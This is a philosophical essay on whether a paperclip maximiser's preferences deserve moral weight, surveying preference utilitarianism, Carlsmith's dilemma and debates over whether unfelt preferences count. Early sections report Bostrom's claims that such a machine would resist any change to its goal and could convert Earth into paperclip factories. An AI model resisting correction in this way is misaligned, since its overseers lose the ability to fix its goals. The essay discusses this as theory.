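# Should a paperclip maximiser's preferences be satisfied? The case for and against counting them equally

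## The paperclip maximiser and the idea that preferences should be satisfied

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial agent whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The maximiser may also want steel, money and its own survival, but only because they lead to more paperclips. Writers on the risks of AI use it to illustrate a very capable machine that cares about nothing humans care about. It also raises a problem for one family of moral theories, in which morality is fundamentally a matter of giving agents what they want, whoever they are and whatever it is. If those theories are right, it is hard to see why the maximiser's preference should count for less than a person's, or why a universe full of paperclips would be a bad result.

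### Bostrom's example

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the example into print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which listed ways in which a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in practically every field, would differ from earlier technology. One was that it need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. This resistance follows from the goal itself, because an agent judges its options by what it wants now, and changing the goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

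Bostrom uses the example again later in the same paper, this time as a warning. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom was worried about what such a machine would do to everyone else, and did not ask whether anyone had a duty to satisfy its preference for paperclips.

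An article on the maximiser on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, gives three reasons for choosing paperclips: humans consider the goal almost worthless, nobody is likely to build a machine with it, and it carries little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has since given a different account of the lesson, in which the designers specify some other goal and the machine's internal processes settle on an arbitrary one, such as making tiny paperclip-shaped squiggles. The goal's worthlessness matters for the moral question because if the machine wanted to cure cancer instead, everyone would approve, and nobody would find out whether they were respecting its preference or merely agreeing with it.

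In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended what he named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that catastrophe follows from the thesis but describes it similarly: nothing in the nature of intelligence rules out wanting only to make paperclips, or to dance the Macarena. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones will be built or which goals are good. Bostrom left open whether there are objective moral facts, and even whether a fully rational agent would have to act on them, since a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to recognise such facts.

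### What a preference is

Here, a preference is an agent's ranking of ways the world could be. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives the example of an animal in the rain that prefers a world in which it is warm and dry. Gallow's version suits machines better. It is a function *D* that assigns a number *D*(*W*) to every possible world *W*, with higher numbers for worlds that better satisfy the agent's desires. The maximiser's function is very simple, because *D*(*W*) is just the number of paperclips in *W*. It doesn't depend on whether the maximiser still exists in *W*, knows about the paperclips, or feels anything about them.

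A preference is satisfied when the world is as the agent prefers, whether or not the agent feels satisfied. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* sets out the standard view, on which it is enough that the desired state of affairs occurs. In a standard example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone meets a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never sees or hears of them again. If the stranger recovers, the desire is satisfied, although the person who had it will never know. Tomasik gives the example of a friend's diary marked private. Reading it goes against the friend's preference even if the friend never finds out. By the same reasoning, paperclips in a distant galaxy satisfy the maximiser's preference just as well as paperclips on its desk.

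People often want things only because they have the facts wrong. Heathwood imagines someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many theorists therefore count idealised preferences, meaning what an agent would prefer if fully informed and after careful reflection. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, distinguished these "true" preferences from the "manifest" ones that show in behaviour. But Tomasik points out that different ways of idealising the same agent may produce different preferences. Satisfying an idealised preference can also fail to benefit the actual person. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, would perhaps love caviar if he had trained his palate, but giving it to him now does him no favour.

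Idealising the maximiser's preferences would at least correct its beliefs about which alloy yields more paperclips. It is harder to say whether reflection would also change its goal of making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis does not settle this, because it concerns skill at choosing means to a goal, and careful reflection may involve more than that.

### Preference utilitarianism

In *Practical Ethics*, Singer summarises classical utilitarianism as the view that an action is right if it produces more net happiness for all affected than any alternative. Preference utilitarians instead hold that the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added up impartially.

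The English philosopher R. M. Hare reached this view from a claim about moral language. If it is wrong for one person to break a promise, it is wrong for anyone else in exactly the same situation, even with the roles reversed. The profile *Richard Hare* gives this as the core of his position. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare turned the claim into a procedure. The decider imagines being in each affected party's situation in turn, with that party's desires instead of their own, and asks what they would then want. Each time, they would want those desires satisfied. The decider's own desires count only as those of one more affected party. Hare classed ideals as a kind of desire, so the procedure treats them the same way, and for the decision "it makes no difference who has the ideal".

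Harsanyi offered a proof. Suppose that each of *n* individuals has preferences consistent enough for a utility function to represent them (*U*₁ for the first individual, and so on), and that the person making the moral judgement has consistent moral preferences too. Suppose also that this judge prefers A to B whenever at least one individual prefers A and nobody prefers B. Then the judge's ranking of outcomes must take the form

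*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ, with every weight *a* greater than zero.

A further assumption, that the judge treats individuals symmetrically, makes all the weights equal. Without it, the earlier assumptions rule out giving anyone on the list a weight of zero but allow a weight of a millionth.

The symmetry assumption also needs a common scale, because doubling all the numbers in one agent's utility function leaves that agent's choices unchanged. Harsanyi measured the strength of one person's preferences by their willingness to take risks. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about winning the $1,000 as about losing the $5. To compare different people, he relied on imaginative empathy, which he justified by their basic psychological similarity, so that method is not much help with a maximiser.

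Harsanyi based his preference utilitarianism on a principle he called preference autonomy, which says that the ultimate criterion for what is good or bad for an individual can only be that individual's own wants. He did not apply this principle fully, since he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. Peter Singer, for many years the best-known defender of preference utilitarianism, no longer holds it. Singer says that his doubts began around 2011 and that, while writing a book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he came to think hedonistic utilitarianism was the most defensible form of utilitarianism. According to Tomasik, Singer now believes that only consciously experienced events matter. On that view, paperclips that nobody experiences would be worth nothing, however much some agent wanted them.

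### The rival theories, with an example

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life go better, and not merely because they are pleasant or wanted. Both can answer preference theorists with an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* that wanting a thing does not seem to make it good. People want to write a great novel, for example, because they think doing so is already worthwhile. But Harsanyi thought hedonism relied on outdated psychology, since someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, not to get a pleasant feeling. He also found no clear criterion for which states of mind belong on an objective list.

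In ordinary life the theories mostly agree. Tomasik guesses that his selfish preferences match his own pleasure and pain about 90% of the time. We need a slightly odd case to see the theories disagree. Suppose a benefactor can do one thing for two people, Ada and Ben. Ada once discovered an orchid on a remote island and wants above all for it to survive. Ben does not care about orchids. The benefactor can send both on a holiday, enrol both on a demanding course where they would learn a great deal and become friends, or save the orchid without either of them ever finding out. Both know what the options involve. The scores are invented, with Ada's first and Ben's second.

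| Outcome | Pleasure | Preference satisfaction | Knowledge and friendship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Course | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Orchid saved | 0 + 0 = 0 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A hedonist ranks the holiday first, then the course, then the orchid. A preference utilitarian puts the orchid first and the course last. Someone whose list of goods contains knowledge and friendship puts the course first and the orchid last.

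If we replace Ada with a maximiser that feels nothing, and the orchid with a crate of paperclips on the far side of the Moon, the scores stay the same, with zeros for pleasure and for knowledge and friendship, and a 9 for preference satisfaction. Of the three theorists, only the preference utilitarian has any reason to send the crate, so the maximiser is primarily a puzzle for that view.

### Wanting something and being better off for it

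The maximiser may want the crate without the crate being good *for* it. Well-being is what is good for someone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but doesn't benefit the painting. People can also want things that don't benefit them. Heathwood cites Robert Adams's example of a person who tells the truth out of love of truthfulness, at great personal sacrifice and for nobody else's benefit. She does what she most wants to do on the whole, yet she seems to be worse off.

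Some desire theorists have tried to identify which desires affect a person's own welfare. According to Heathwood, Mark Overvold counted only desires for states of affairs that can obtain at a given time only if the person exists at that time. Paperclips can exist without the maximiser, so under this rule a universe of paperclips would not benefit it. Heathwood thinks the rule may exclude too much, since a devoted fan seems to benefit when the team wins, and has suggested counting the desires whose fulfilment the subject is aware of. The maximiser would then benefit only from the paperclips it knows about.

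What most people want differs from what is good for them only in particular cases, but for the maximiser this difference extends to everything it wants. It wants paperclips for neither its own benefit nor anyone else's. Bostrom observed that an artificial agent need not place any final value on its own survival, and a maximiser would melt itself down for wire if that led to one more paperclip overall.

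Whether preference utilitarianism applies to the paperclip maximiser depends on the version. Harsanyi's principle is about what is good for an individual, so it supports making paperclips only if getting them is good for the maximiser, which is in doubt. Hare's procedure doesn't depend on that. Anyone who imagines being the maximiser, with its desires and none of their own, wishes for paperclips, and under Hare's procedure that wish is enough. Hare's argument therefore seems stronger for this agent, provided the maximiser has a point of view to imagine, which a machine without consciousness may not have.

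### Counting, counting equally and maximising

"Should the maximiser's preferences be satisfied?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether its preferences count at all. In Harsanyi's formula, this means asking whether the maximiser is one of the *n* individuals, and the theorem takes the list of individuals as given.

A wish of the maximiser's might count but weigh very little, even if it is as strong as one of Ben's. Tomasik is willing to give a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 degrees an extremely tiny weight, but he would still rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He also imagines conscious aliens whose overriding goal is to compute digits of pi, and thinks a preference utilitarian would care about their success to some degree, depending on their moral weight.

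People who give the maximiser and Ben equal standing can still disagree about whether to maximise total satisfaction. Suppose there is land to divide between the two. Ben gets less and less out of each further hectare, while the maximiser gets as much from the thousandth as from the first. Past a certain point, someone who maximises total satisfaction gives every remaining hectare to the maximiser. Someone who takes equal standing to mean equal shares gives each of them half, so the two approaches can differ over nearly half the land.

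## The argument for giving the maximiser's preferences equal weight

The case for counting the maximiser's preferences equally rests mostly on claims that many people already accept about how to treat one another, and applies them to an unusual agent. There is a different reason to doubt each step.

1. *Satisfying a preference is good for its own sake.* Moral realists, who think some things are good or bad whatever anyone prefers, can answer that a final goal may be mistaken and that satisfying a mistaken one does no good.
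2. *It makes no difference what the preference is for.* Some philosophers reply that only legitimate preferences count morally for their own sake, and that a sadist's preferences, for example, are not legitimate.
3. *It makes no difference where the preference came from.* A hard case is preference mutation, in which a copying error or a similar accident, and not reflection, changes what an agent or its descendants want.
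4. *The maximiser has preferences.* It ranks possible worlds, but if it feels nothing it may not be a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake.
5. *So its preferences count equally with equally strong human ones.* Anyone who says this needs some way to compare how strongly a machine and a person want things.
6. *So when enough is at stake, its preferences should prevail.* People who accept equal weight may still refuse to maximise the total, and offer the maximiser tolerance or a fair share.

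The first four steps do not quite imply the fifth. Somebody could accept all of them and add that human preferences count double because humans have them. So the argument also needs the assumption that it makes no difference *who* has a preference. Step 6 also requires that satisfactions add up across agents, as they do in Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Step 4 has the simplest support. We work out what other people want from what they will pay, fight and trade for, and the maximiser would do all three to get paperclips.

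### Demands that nothing opposes

In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an 1891 address, the American philosopher William James directly defended the idea that every preference has a claim on us. He imagined a universe of purely physical things, without even a spectator, in which no state would be better than any other. If we add one being who feels some things to be good, those things are good, because there is no outside standard that the being could fail to meet. If we add a second being, their demands may conflict. James could find no moral order above the two beings that makes one demand valid and the other invalid, though he thought people tend to imagine one. He found only the demands themselves, and wrote that a desire "makes itself valid by the fact that it exists at all". He concluded that even the slightest demand of the weakest creature ought to be satisfied, unless some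 other creature demands the opposite.

James also thought the content of a demand was irrelevant. He went through the proposed essences of goodness, including happiness, the survival of the species and the will of God, and found that none covered everything people count as good. The only thing he found common to all goods was that somebody demanded them, and the demand could be "for anything under the sun".

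His address also supports the claim about origins. He thought that a passion for poetry, a liking for music and a tendency to seasickness all come from incidental complications in the structure of the brain, and he considered some people's sense of abstract justice just as eccentric. But he insisted that where ideals come from is a separate question from what "good" means. If accidental origins disqualified a preference, many of the preferences humans care about would be disqualified too.

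Tomasik makes a similar numerical argument. In a universe containing only Chris, who cares only about his duty to build domino towers, building them is in some sense the ethical thing to do. Then Dorothy arrives, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers. If she holds her view twice as strongly as Chris holds his, Tomasik gives it twice the consideration, and Chris should not build the towers. With more agents, the same method leads to preference utilitarianism.

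Both arguments begin with the plausible claim that nothing would matter if nobody cared about anything. It doesn't follow that whatever anybody cares about matters, because caring might be necessary for value without being enough for it. James responded by putting the burden of proof on anyone who says a demand ought not to be satisfied. A hedonist could answer that demands matter because it feels bad to have them refused. James didn't need to separate the demand from the feeling, since he assumed that anything with desires was conscious. His argument therefore strongly supports counting the preferences of a maximiser that longs for paperclips, but it doesn't support counting those of a maximiser that feels nothing.

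### Equal consideration of interests

Singer gives the best-known argument that if a preference counts, it counts equally. He imagines someone who has gathered fruit and is deciding whether to eat it all or share it. Before they think about ethics, only their own interests bear on the decision. Singer uses "interests" broadly, to cover nearly anything a person desires. When they start to think ethically, they have to accept that their interests cannot count for more simply because they are their own, so they must weigh the interests of everyone the decision affects. Singer calls this the principle of equal consideration of interests, and sums it up as "an interest is an interest", whoever has it.

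Equal consideration can lead to unequal treatment. In Singer's example, a rescuer with two shots of morphine finds two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain with a gashed thigh. If a second shot for the crushed leg would relieve more pain than a first shot for the thigh, equal consideration favours giving both shots to the victim with the crushed leg. A maximiser could easily be in that victim's position, as it was when dividing land with Ben.

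For Singer, equality is a principle about how much consideration to give, and the only qualification for it is having interests. He does not base it on any ability that people share. He asks us to imagine a society that gives people an intelligence test and makes those who score below 100 the slaves of those who score above 125. This would be abhorrent even though the groups differ in what the test measures, so the claim to equality cannot depend on people being alike.

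Singer (1989), in *All Animals Are Equal*, extended this principle to other species. He recalls that when Mary Wollstonecraft argued for women's rights in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor published an anonymous parody arguing that the same reasoning would give rights to "brutes". Taylor meant this as a refutation, but Singer accepts that the reasoning carries over, at least as far as equal consideration. He argues that pigs have no use for a vote, but their suffering counts as much as the same amount of human suffering, and discounting it because of their species is as arbitrary as discounting someone's pain because of their race. One could extend the argument to artificial agents, since if species is irrelevant, it is hard to see why it would matter that an agent runs on silicon.

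Singer himself limits equal consideration to sentient beings, those that can suffer or enjoy things. Kicking a stone along the road does not harm its interests, because a stone cannot suffer and so has none. On this view, a maximiser that enjoyed paperclips and suffered without them would qualify for equal consideration, but one that felt nothing would have no interests to consider.

A second way to accept the principle and still give the maximiser nothing is to define interests narrowly. Equal consideration requires us to ignore *whose* interest something is, but it doesn't define what an interest is. The fruit example counts whatever people desire, a definition broad enough to include paperclips. Someone who thinks that interests consist of health, friendship and freedom from pain could assess the maximiser impartially and find that it has none. Singer's principle is therefore good support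 for the assumption that it makes no difference who has a preference, but much weaker support for step 2, that it makes no difference what the preference is for.

Like James, Singer relies on a burden of proof. He argues that weighing up everyone's interests is the position we reach first, and that people who want to go beyond it need to give reasons. He doesn't claim this proves utilitarianism, and he grants that ideals such as justice, individual rights and the sanctity of life can also be universal in the required sense.

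### Changing places

Hare started from the principle that a moral judgement must still hold when people swap roles, which he called universalisability. In one of his examples, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. B wants to imprison A. But if B says that he ought to, he has to accept that C ought to imprison him, and he is unwilling to accept that.

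Hare recognised in 1963 that universalisability has no moral content of its own. It forces people to choose between judgements that contradict each other, and their choice depends on what they want. So B could consistently hold that all debtors belong in prison, himself included. Likewise, somebody who melts down the maximiser's paperclips to make railway track could say without contradiction, "If I were a paperclip maximiser, people should melt down my paperclips too."

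Hare's full procedure rules this reply out by requiring anyone who imagines being the maximiser to give its wish as much force now as it would have for them as the maximiser. This requirement is much more controversial. Many people would hope that their friends would not indulge them if they ever came to care only about paperclips. These people fully understand what they would want as maximisers, but they don't want that preference satisfied. Universalisability alone cannot settle whether they are making a mistake, because that is close to the question the argument was supposed to answer.

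The golden rule, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, is an older version of the same idea. Singer lists the rule, Hare's universalisability and the utilitarian maxim that each counts for one as ways of taking a universal point of view. But how the rule applies to the maximiser depends on how we describe what we would like. Most of us would like a good meal, but it would make no sense to cook one for the maximiser. We would also like others to take our wishes seriously, and under that description the rule requires us to take the maximiser's wish for paperclips seriously.

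Harsanyi read the rule in this second way. In a passage that Heath (1988) quotes, he says that a sympathetic observer must judge an action's consequences by the attitudes and preferences of the people it affects, and that only a theory of this kind does full justice to the golden rule. Tomasik gives a personal reason for agreeing. He cares most about reducing suffering. A helper who only wanted to make him happy would wipe that concern from his brain and fill him with drugs, but he would much prefer the helper to do what he wants. Extending the same courtesy to others means respecting their preferences, even when those preferences have nothing to do with pleasure.

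In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita describes Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy as immensely influential in welfare economics, but also disturbing.

### Carlsmith's dilemma about imposing your will

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a dilemma for anyone who wants to help others impartially. The helper can try to satisfy all of the recipient's idealised preferences, or use some other account of what is good for people, such as pleasure or a list of goods. Carlsmith dislikes the implications of both.

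Suppose a helper who wants to benefit Carlsmith can either send him a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia, which he will never see. On most accounts of welfare, the cruise does more for him. But he asks for the better chance of utopia, and says he would be extremely annoyed to get the cruise. His wish is harmless and rather admirable, and he would still have it if he were fully informed and had reflected on it. If the helper sends the cruise ticket anyway "for his sake", the helper seems to be acting on their own wishes rather than his. Views that favour sending the ticket fail a kind of golden-rule test, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano has also discussed.

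In Carlsmith's other example, Sally wants pleasure for Sally, and Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. The helper can give five units of pleasure to each of them, or nine units to Sally and none to Bob. A hedonist compares ten units with nine and chooses the even split. Sally would obviously prefer to have nine. Bob's view depends on what "mostly" means. If Sally's pleasure gets a share *w* of his concern and his own pleasure gets the rest, the even split is worth

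5*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5

to him, and the other option is worth 9*w*. He prefers to see Sally get all nine units if *w* is more than 5/9, or about 56%. In that case both of them want the same thing, and the only person who prefers the even split is the altruist. The hedonist has also violated Harsanyi's condition about options that somebody prefers and nobody opposes.

A moral realist can defend the hedonist. If it is a fact that pleasure is what is good for people, the helper was acting on that fact, and the remaining dispute is a familiar one about paternalism. Subjectivists, who think that an agent's reasons depend on that agent's own idealised preferences, can't use this defence. On their view, nothing in the universe establishes that pleasure is what is good for Bob and Sally, and the helper simply chose it for them. Carlsmith compares the helper to Johnny Appleseed, an American famous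 for planting apple trees, who gives apple trees to farmers who wanted cherry trees. He can't claim that apple trees make farms objectively better, because he is only acting on his own preference for them.

People who are helped in ways they would not have chosen usually still get something worth having. Carlsmith imagines a grandmother who gives Billy a wildflower guide when he would much rather have an Xbox, though he still prefers the guide to nothing. But a paperclip maximiser values pleasure, friendship and knowledge only as means to paperclips, so a helper who insists on human ideas of welfare might have nothing to offer that it wants for its own sake.

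The alternative is to follow everyone's full ranking. Then nobody can complain that the helper has put its own idea of what is good for them ahead of what they want. But the helper has become a preference utilitarian, and has to serve whatever preferences exist. Carlsmith imagines a machine that keeps producing AI systems, each with a randomly chosen ranking of possible worlds, and a helper that in effect randomises the universe by trying to satisfy them all. Enough distant maximisers could require the helper to spend all its effort on paperclip factories, and enough sadists could require it to spend that effort on causing suffering. The helper might decide to ignore the sadists, but then somebody has to choose whose preferences to ignore, which is open to the original complaint about imposing one's will.

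Carlsmith himself concludes that imposing one's will to some extent is the lesser evil. We have an idea of what good lives look like, and we can offer it mainly to those who want it. He would still do a lot to help other agents on their own terms.

I think the dilemma supports the maximiser's case less than it first appears to.

Nobody else loses anything when Carlsmith gets his better chance of utopia, and Sally and Bob agree with each other, but the maximiser's wishes will often conflict with other people's. If the same steel could go into paperclips or hospital beds, every way of using it goes against somebody's wishes. Adding up the strengths of the preferences is one way to decide, but a subjectivist has no higher authority for that method either. The examples do support the narrower claim that when a gift affects only the maximiser, the helper should follow the maximiser's ranking in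 choosing it.

### Counting grass and adding tennis balls

Paperclip maximisers make people think of a machine destroying the planet, so a strange preference that harms nobody is a fairer test of whether it matters what a preference is for. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) describes an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls thinks a person's good consists in successfully carrying out a rational plan of life, so he concludes that counting grass is good for this man.

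Rawls found the case surprising because he believed that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, tends to prefer chess. He would therefore first look for another explanation of the grass-counter's behaviour, such as a neurosis that makes the man avoid human company. But if the man by nature enjoys only this, and there is no feasible way to change him, then the oddness of the activity is no objection.

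Rawls's grass-counter example only partly supports step 2. The man *enjoys* counting grass, so a hedonist would also say that counting it is good for him. Rawls is also describing what is good for the man, not what other people owe him. In Rawls's theory, principles of justice limit which plans people may pursue, so a strong desire to count grass doesn't entitle the man to other people's lawns.

Carlsmith changes the example so that the man gets no pleasure from counting. He also imagines another man, who wants the number of tennis balls in a faraway box to be even but will never find out whether it is. Carlsmith would happily add a ball to the box. He says he would do this not only because it takes little effort, but because he feels direct sympathy when he tries to see the world through the man's eyes. He adds that some of the things he likes himself would look silly to aliens. Tomasik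 similarly finds some human values no less absurd than wanting to compute digits of pi.

However, Carlsmith pictures the man hoping, praying and weeping, so it is hard to know how much of our sympathy is for his preference and how much is for his distress. Adding the ball will not relieve his distress, since he never hears about it. But we might feel the urge to help him anyway, just as people shout advice at characters in films.

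The favour also places very little burden on the helper, so the fact that he should do it is little evidence for equal weight. Suppose the man's wish has a strength of 1,000 on some common scale, and the burden of adding the ball is 1 on the same scale. The helper should add it if the wish gets more than one thousandth of full weight. So somebody who gives the wish full weight and somebody who gives it one hundredth of full weight will both add the ball. If the burden rises to 500, only the first will.

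Suppose the favour is expensive because the box is on another continent, and a benefactor can pay either for the journey or for an operation that would restore a stranger's sight. The stranger wants to see exactly as much as the man wants an even number of balls. Under equal weight, and leaving aside effects on anyone else, the benefactor has no reason to prefer the operation. If the man's wish is even slightly stronger, the benefactor should pay for the journey and leave the stranger blind. Very few people would accept this. Carlsmith, who is more sympathetic to odd preferences than most, leaves open how much he would pay for the ball, but says outright that he would not give up saving lives and preventing suffering to build paperclip factories for distant maximisers.

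A defender of equal weight can say that we aren't imagining the case as described. We find it hard to believe that anyone could want an even number of tennis balls as badly as a blind person wants to see, so we discount the wish, much as Rawls looked for a neurosis. That probably explains some of the reluctance, but it is less convincing as a full explanation, because most people would still choose the operation after agreeing that the two wishes are equally strong. Anyone who does so has rejected equal weight, and needs to say whether that is because an even number of tennis balls is not worth wanting or because the man will never feel the difference.

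## Whether a preference counts if nobody feels it

Carlsmith describes two paperclip maximisers. One lies awake in her robot bed, hoping for more paperclips and picturing the shine of the steel. Carlsmith would happily make her a few, even if she never found out. The other is a mobile factory running sophisticated software, which has no consciousness or emotion and turns everything it owns into paperclips. It respects property rights, so it threatens nobody, but Carlsmith's sympathy for it fades quickly.

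The conscious machine and the unconscious one both rank worlds by how many paperclips they contain. If morality is about satisfying preferences, it is odd that removing consciousness should matter so much when the preference remains. Carlsmith is uneasy about this. He suspects that he favours whatever happens to trigger his sympathy, but he has no enthusiasm for serving an unconscious factory.

His factory lacks both the emotion and the consciousness of his other machine. We can separate these by adding a third machine, a dispassionate maximiser that consciously thinks about paperclips and judges them important but never feels longing or satisfaction. Philosophers disagree about which of the three have preferences that count.

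| What a preference needs in order to count | Longing maximiser | Dispassionate maximiser | Mobile factory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent feels it | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| The agent is conscious | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| The agent acts on beliefs and goals | Counts | Counts | Counts |

### Only felt preferences

The simplest reason to think the maximiser has preferences is that it would work hard to get paperclips. Heathwood (2019) argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that such behaviour is evidence of the wrong kind of desire. He distinguishes a behavioural sense of wanting, in which people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, from another in which they want only what genuinely attracts them. Someone who longs for a country walk but goes to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead wants the visit more in the behavioural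 sense, because he chooses it, but only the walk appeals to him. Economists like the behavioural sense because they can measure it, but Heathwood points out that this doesn't show it is the right one for a theory of welfare.

Heathwood thinks that only genuine attraction affects how well someone's life goes. He argues mainly that this restriction solves several problems for desire theories at once. One problem comes from Parfit's case in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning you strongly desire another dose, and you always have one available. Neither the desire nor the dose feels pleasant or painful. If satisfying any desire is good for you, the addiction benefits you every day, which is hard to believe.

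Another case concerns the strength of desires. Lois, a museum visitor, overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. She would pay more to avoid that than to get almost anything else she wants that day. If we measure desires by hypothetical choices, she has just acquired a very strong desire that is already satisfied. But overhearing the remark has not made her day any better. The mobile factory's desire for paperclips is strong in the same way, because the factory would trade anything else for them. If satisfying a desire with this kind of strength does not benefit Lois, it is hard to see why the same kind of strength should entitle the factory to much of the world's steel.

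The factory's closest human counterpart is probably Radio Man, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radio Man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he has no interest in music or news. Quinn could not see how this disposition gave Radio Man any reason to turn on radios, even when doing so had no downside. If it gives him no reason, it can hardly give his neighbours a reason to help him do so.

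Heathwood's theory is about welfare, so it doesn't directly challenge Hare's version of preference utilitarianism. But Hare's version is already hard to apply to the factory, because it requires us to imagine the point of view of whoever has the preference, and the factory has no point of view.

### Conscious agents without feelings

The best case for counting the dispassionate maximiser comes from Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", a stricter version of the aliens in *Star Trek*. They consciously perceive, think and act, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They can still have projects, such as advancing science, because they judge them important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He would not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human either.

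Chalmers supports this judgement by asking about humans whose emotions are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if removing the last trace of emotion made a huge difference to how much they matter. If they matter much less, real people with muted emotions presumably matter less than excitable ones, which he also finds monstrous.

One objection is that Vulcans could not want anything. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists attribute "wanting" and "liking" to different systems in the brain and argue that each can occur without the other. People also do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure.

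Chalmers tentatively suggests that consciousness matters because things are only meaningful *to* a conscious being. This would answer Carlsmith's puzzle. A preference might be what makes paperclips worth providing, but only if the agent is conscious, just as striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen.

However, Chalmers's examples mostly concern killing, and an agent's life can matter even if some of its goals don't. He thinks it would also be very seriously wrong to kill a "pure thinker", which consciously thinks about mathematics but has no motivation to act. If he is right, the wrongness of killing a Vulcan need not come from frustrating its preferences. So we could refuse to scrap the dispassionate maximiser to save an hour's drive and still be indifferent to how many paperclips exist. Chalmers does say that unfelt desires in a conscious creature are about as morally significant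 as felt ones. To test that, we could instead consider how much we should sacrifice to advance a Vulcan's favourite science after it dies naturally.

Chalmers is less sure about agents with no consciousness. He considers "zombies", which are as much like humans as possible except that they experience nothing. He would save one conscious human rather than five zombies. But if he had to choose between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, he would in practice sacrifice the chicken, because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, a planet of a billion zombies matters, in expectation, as much as a million chickens. The same reasoning gives the mobile factory's preferences some weight, but far less than equal weight.

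### Agency without consciousness

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that consciousness probably has no special moral importance. He assumes that the mind is entirely physical, so he thinks subjective experience either does not really exist or is a physical process quite unlike what we seem to find when we look inward. If it doesn't exist, it can't be what makes anyone matter.

If consciousness does exist, Kammerer sees two problems. Suppose consciousness in humans turns out to be a way of broadcasting information around the brain. An octopus might have something that partly resembles this, and there may be no further fact about whether the resemblance is close enough. We would have to decide whether to call it consciousness, which seems a poor way to settle whether the octopus matters. The second problem is that we are confident pain is bad because it seems so obviously bad when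 we attend to it. If introspection misleads us about what pain is, we should trust it less about whether pain is bad.

Kammerer suggests basing ethics on desires instead, since we can define a desire by what it does. An animal's pain would then be bad because the animal wants it to stop. He thinks satisfying desires matters because desiring something makes it matter to the creature that desires it. If having a desire in this sense is enough, paperclips can matter to a paperclip maximiser even if it feels nothing.

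This view has some appeal even for people who find the factory ridiculous. If scientists proved that nobody had ever been conscious in the sense philosophers have in mind, most of us would still care about what people wanted, and few would conclude that we could force them to work against their will.

But Kammerer's argument does more to weaken the case for consciousness than to support one for desires. We presumably became confident that desires matter by having them, and we feel the desires we know best, such as hunger and fear. If we have to set those feelings aside, we might conclude that less matters than we thought. Kammerer accepts that his argument undermines part of our reason for caring about animal pain, and he leaves open what could replace it. His starting point is also controversial, since someone who thinks consciousness is not physical can reject both problems. The philosopher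 Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of consciousness against him, and *Sentientism still under threat* (2024) is Kammerer's reply.

### Thermostats, viruses and firms

Counting unfelt preferences risks counting far too many. If having a preference just means behaving in ways that can be usefully predicted by assuming a want, then a thermostat wants the room at 22.5 degrees, a virus wants more copies of itself and a forest fire wants to spread.

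Tomasik responds by giving such things an extremely small weight, but small weights add up. A human body contains roughly 2 × 10²⁸ electrons. If each electron had a "preference" with 10⁻²⁰ of the weight of a person's, and all these "preferences" were for the same thing, together they would count as much as the preferences of about 200 million people.

People who think agency is enough therefore need a more demanding account of preferences. One natural condition is that the agent has beliefs and acts on them. Even Heathwood's behavioural desires dispose people to do what they *believe* would get them what they want. A simple thermostat closes a circuit when a strip of metal bends, and it is a stretch to say that it believes anything. The mobile factory easily meets the condition, since it changes its plans if it reads a false report of a steel shortage.

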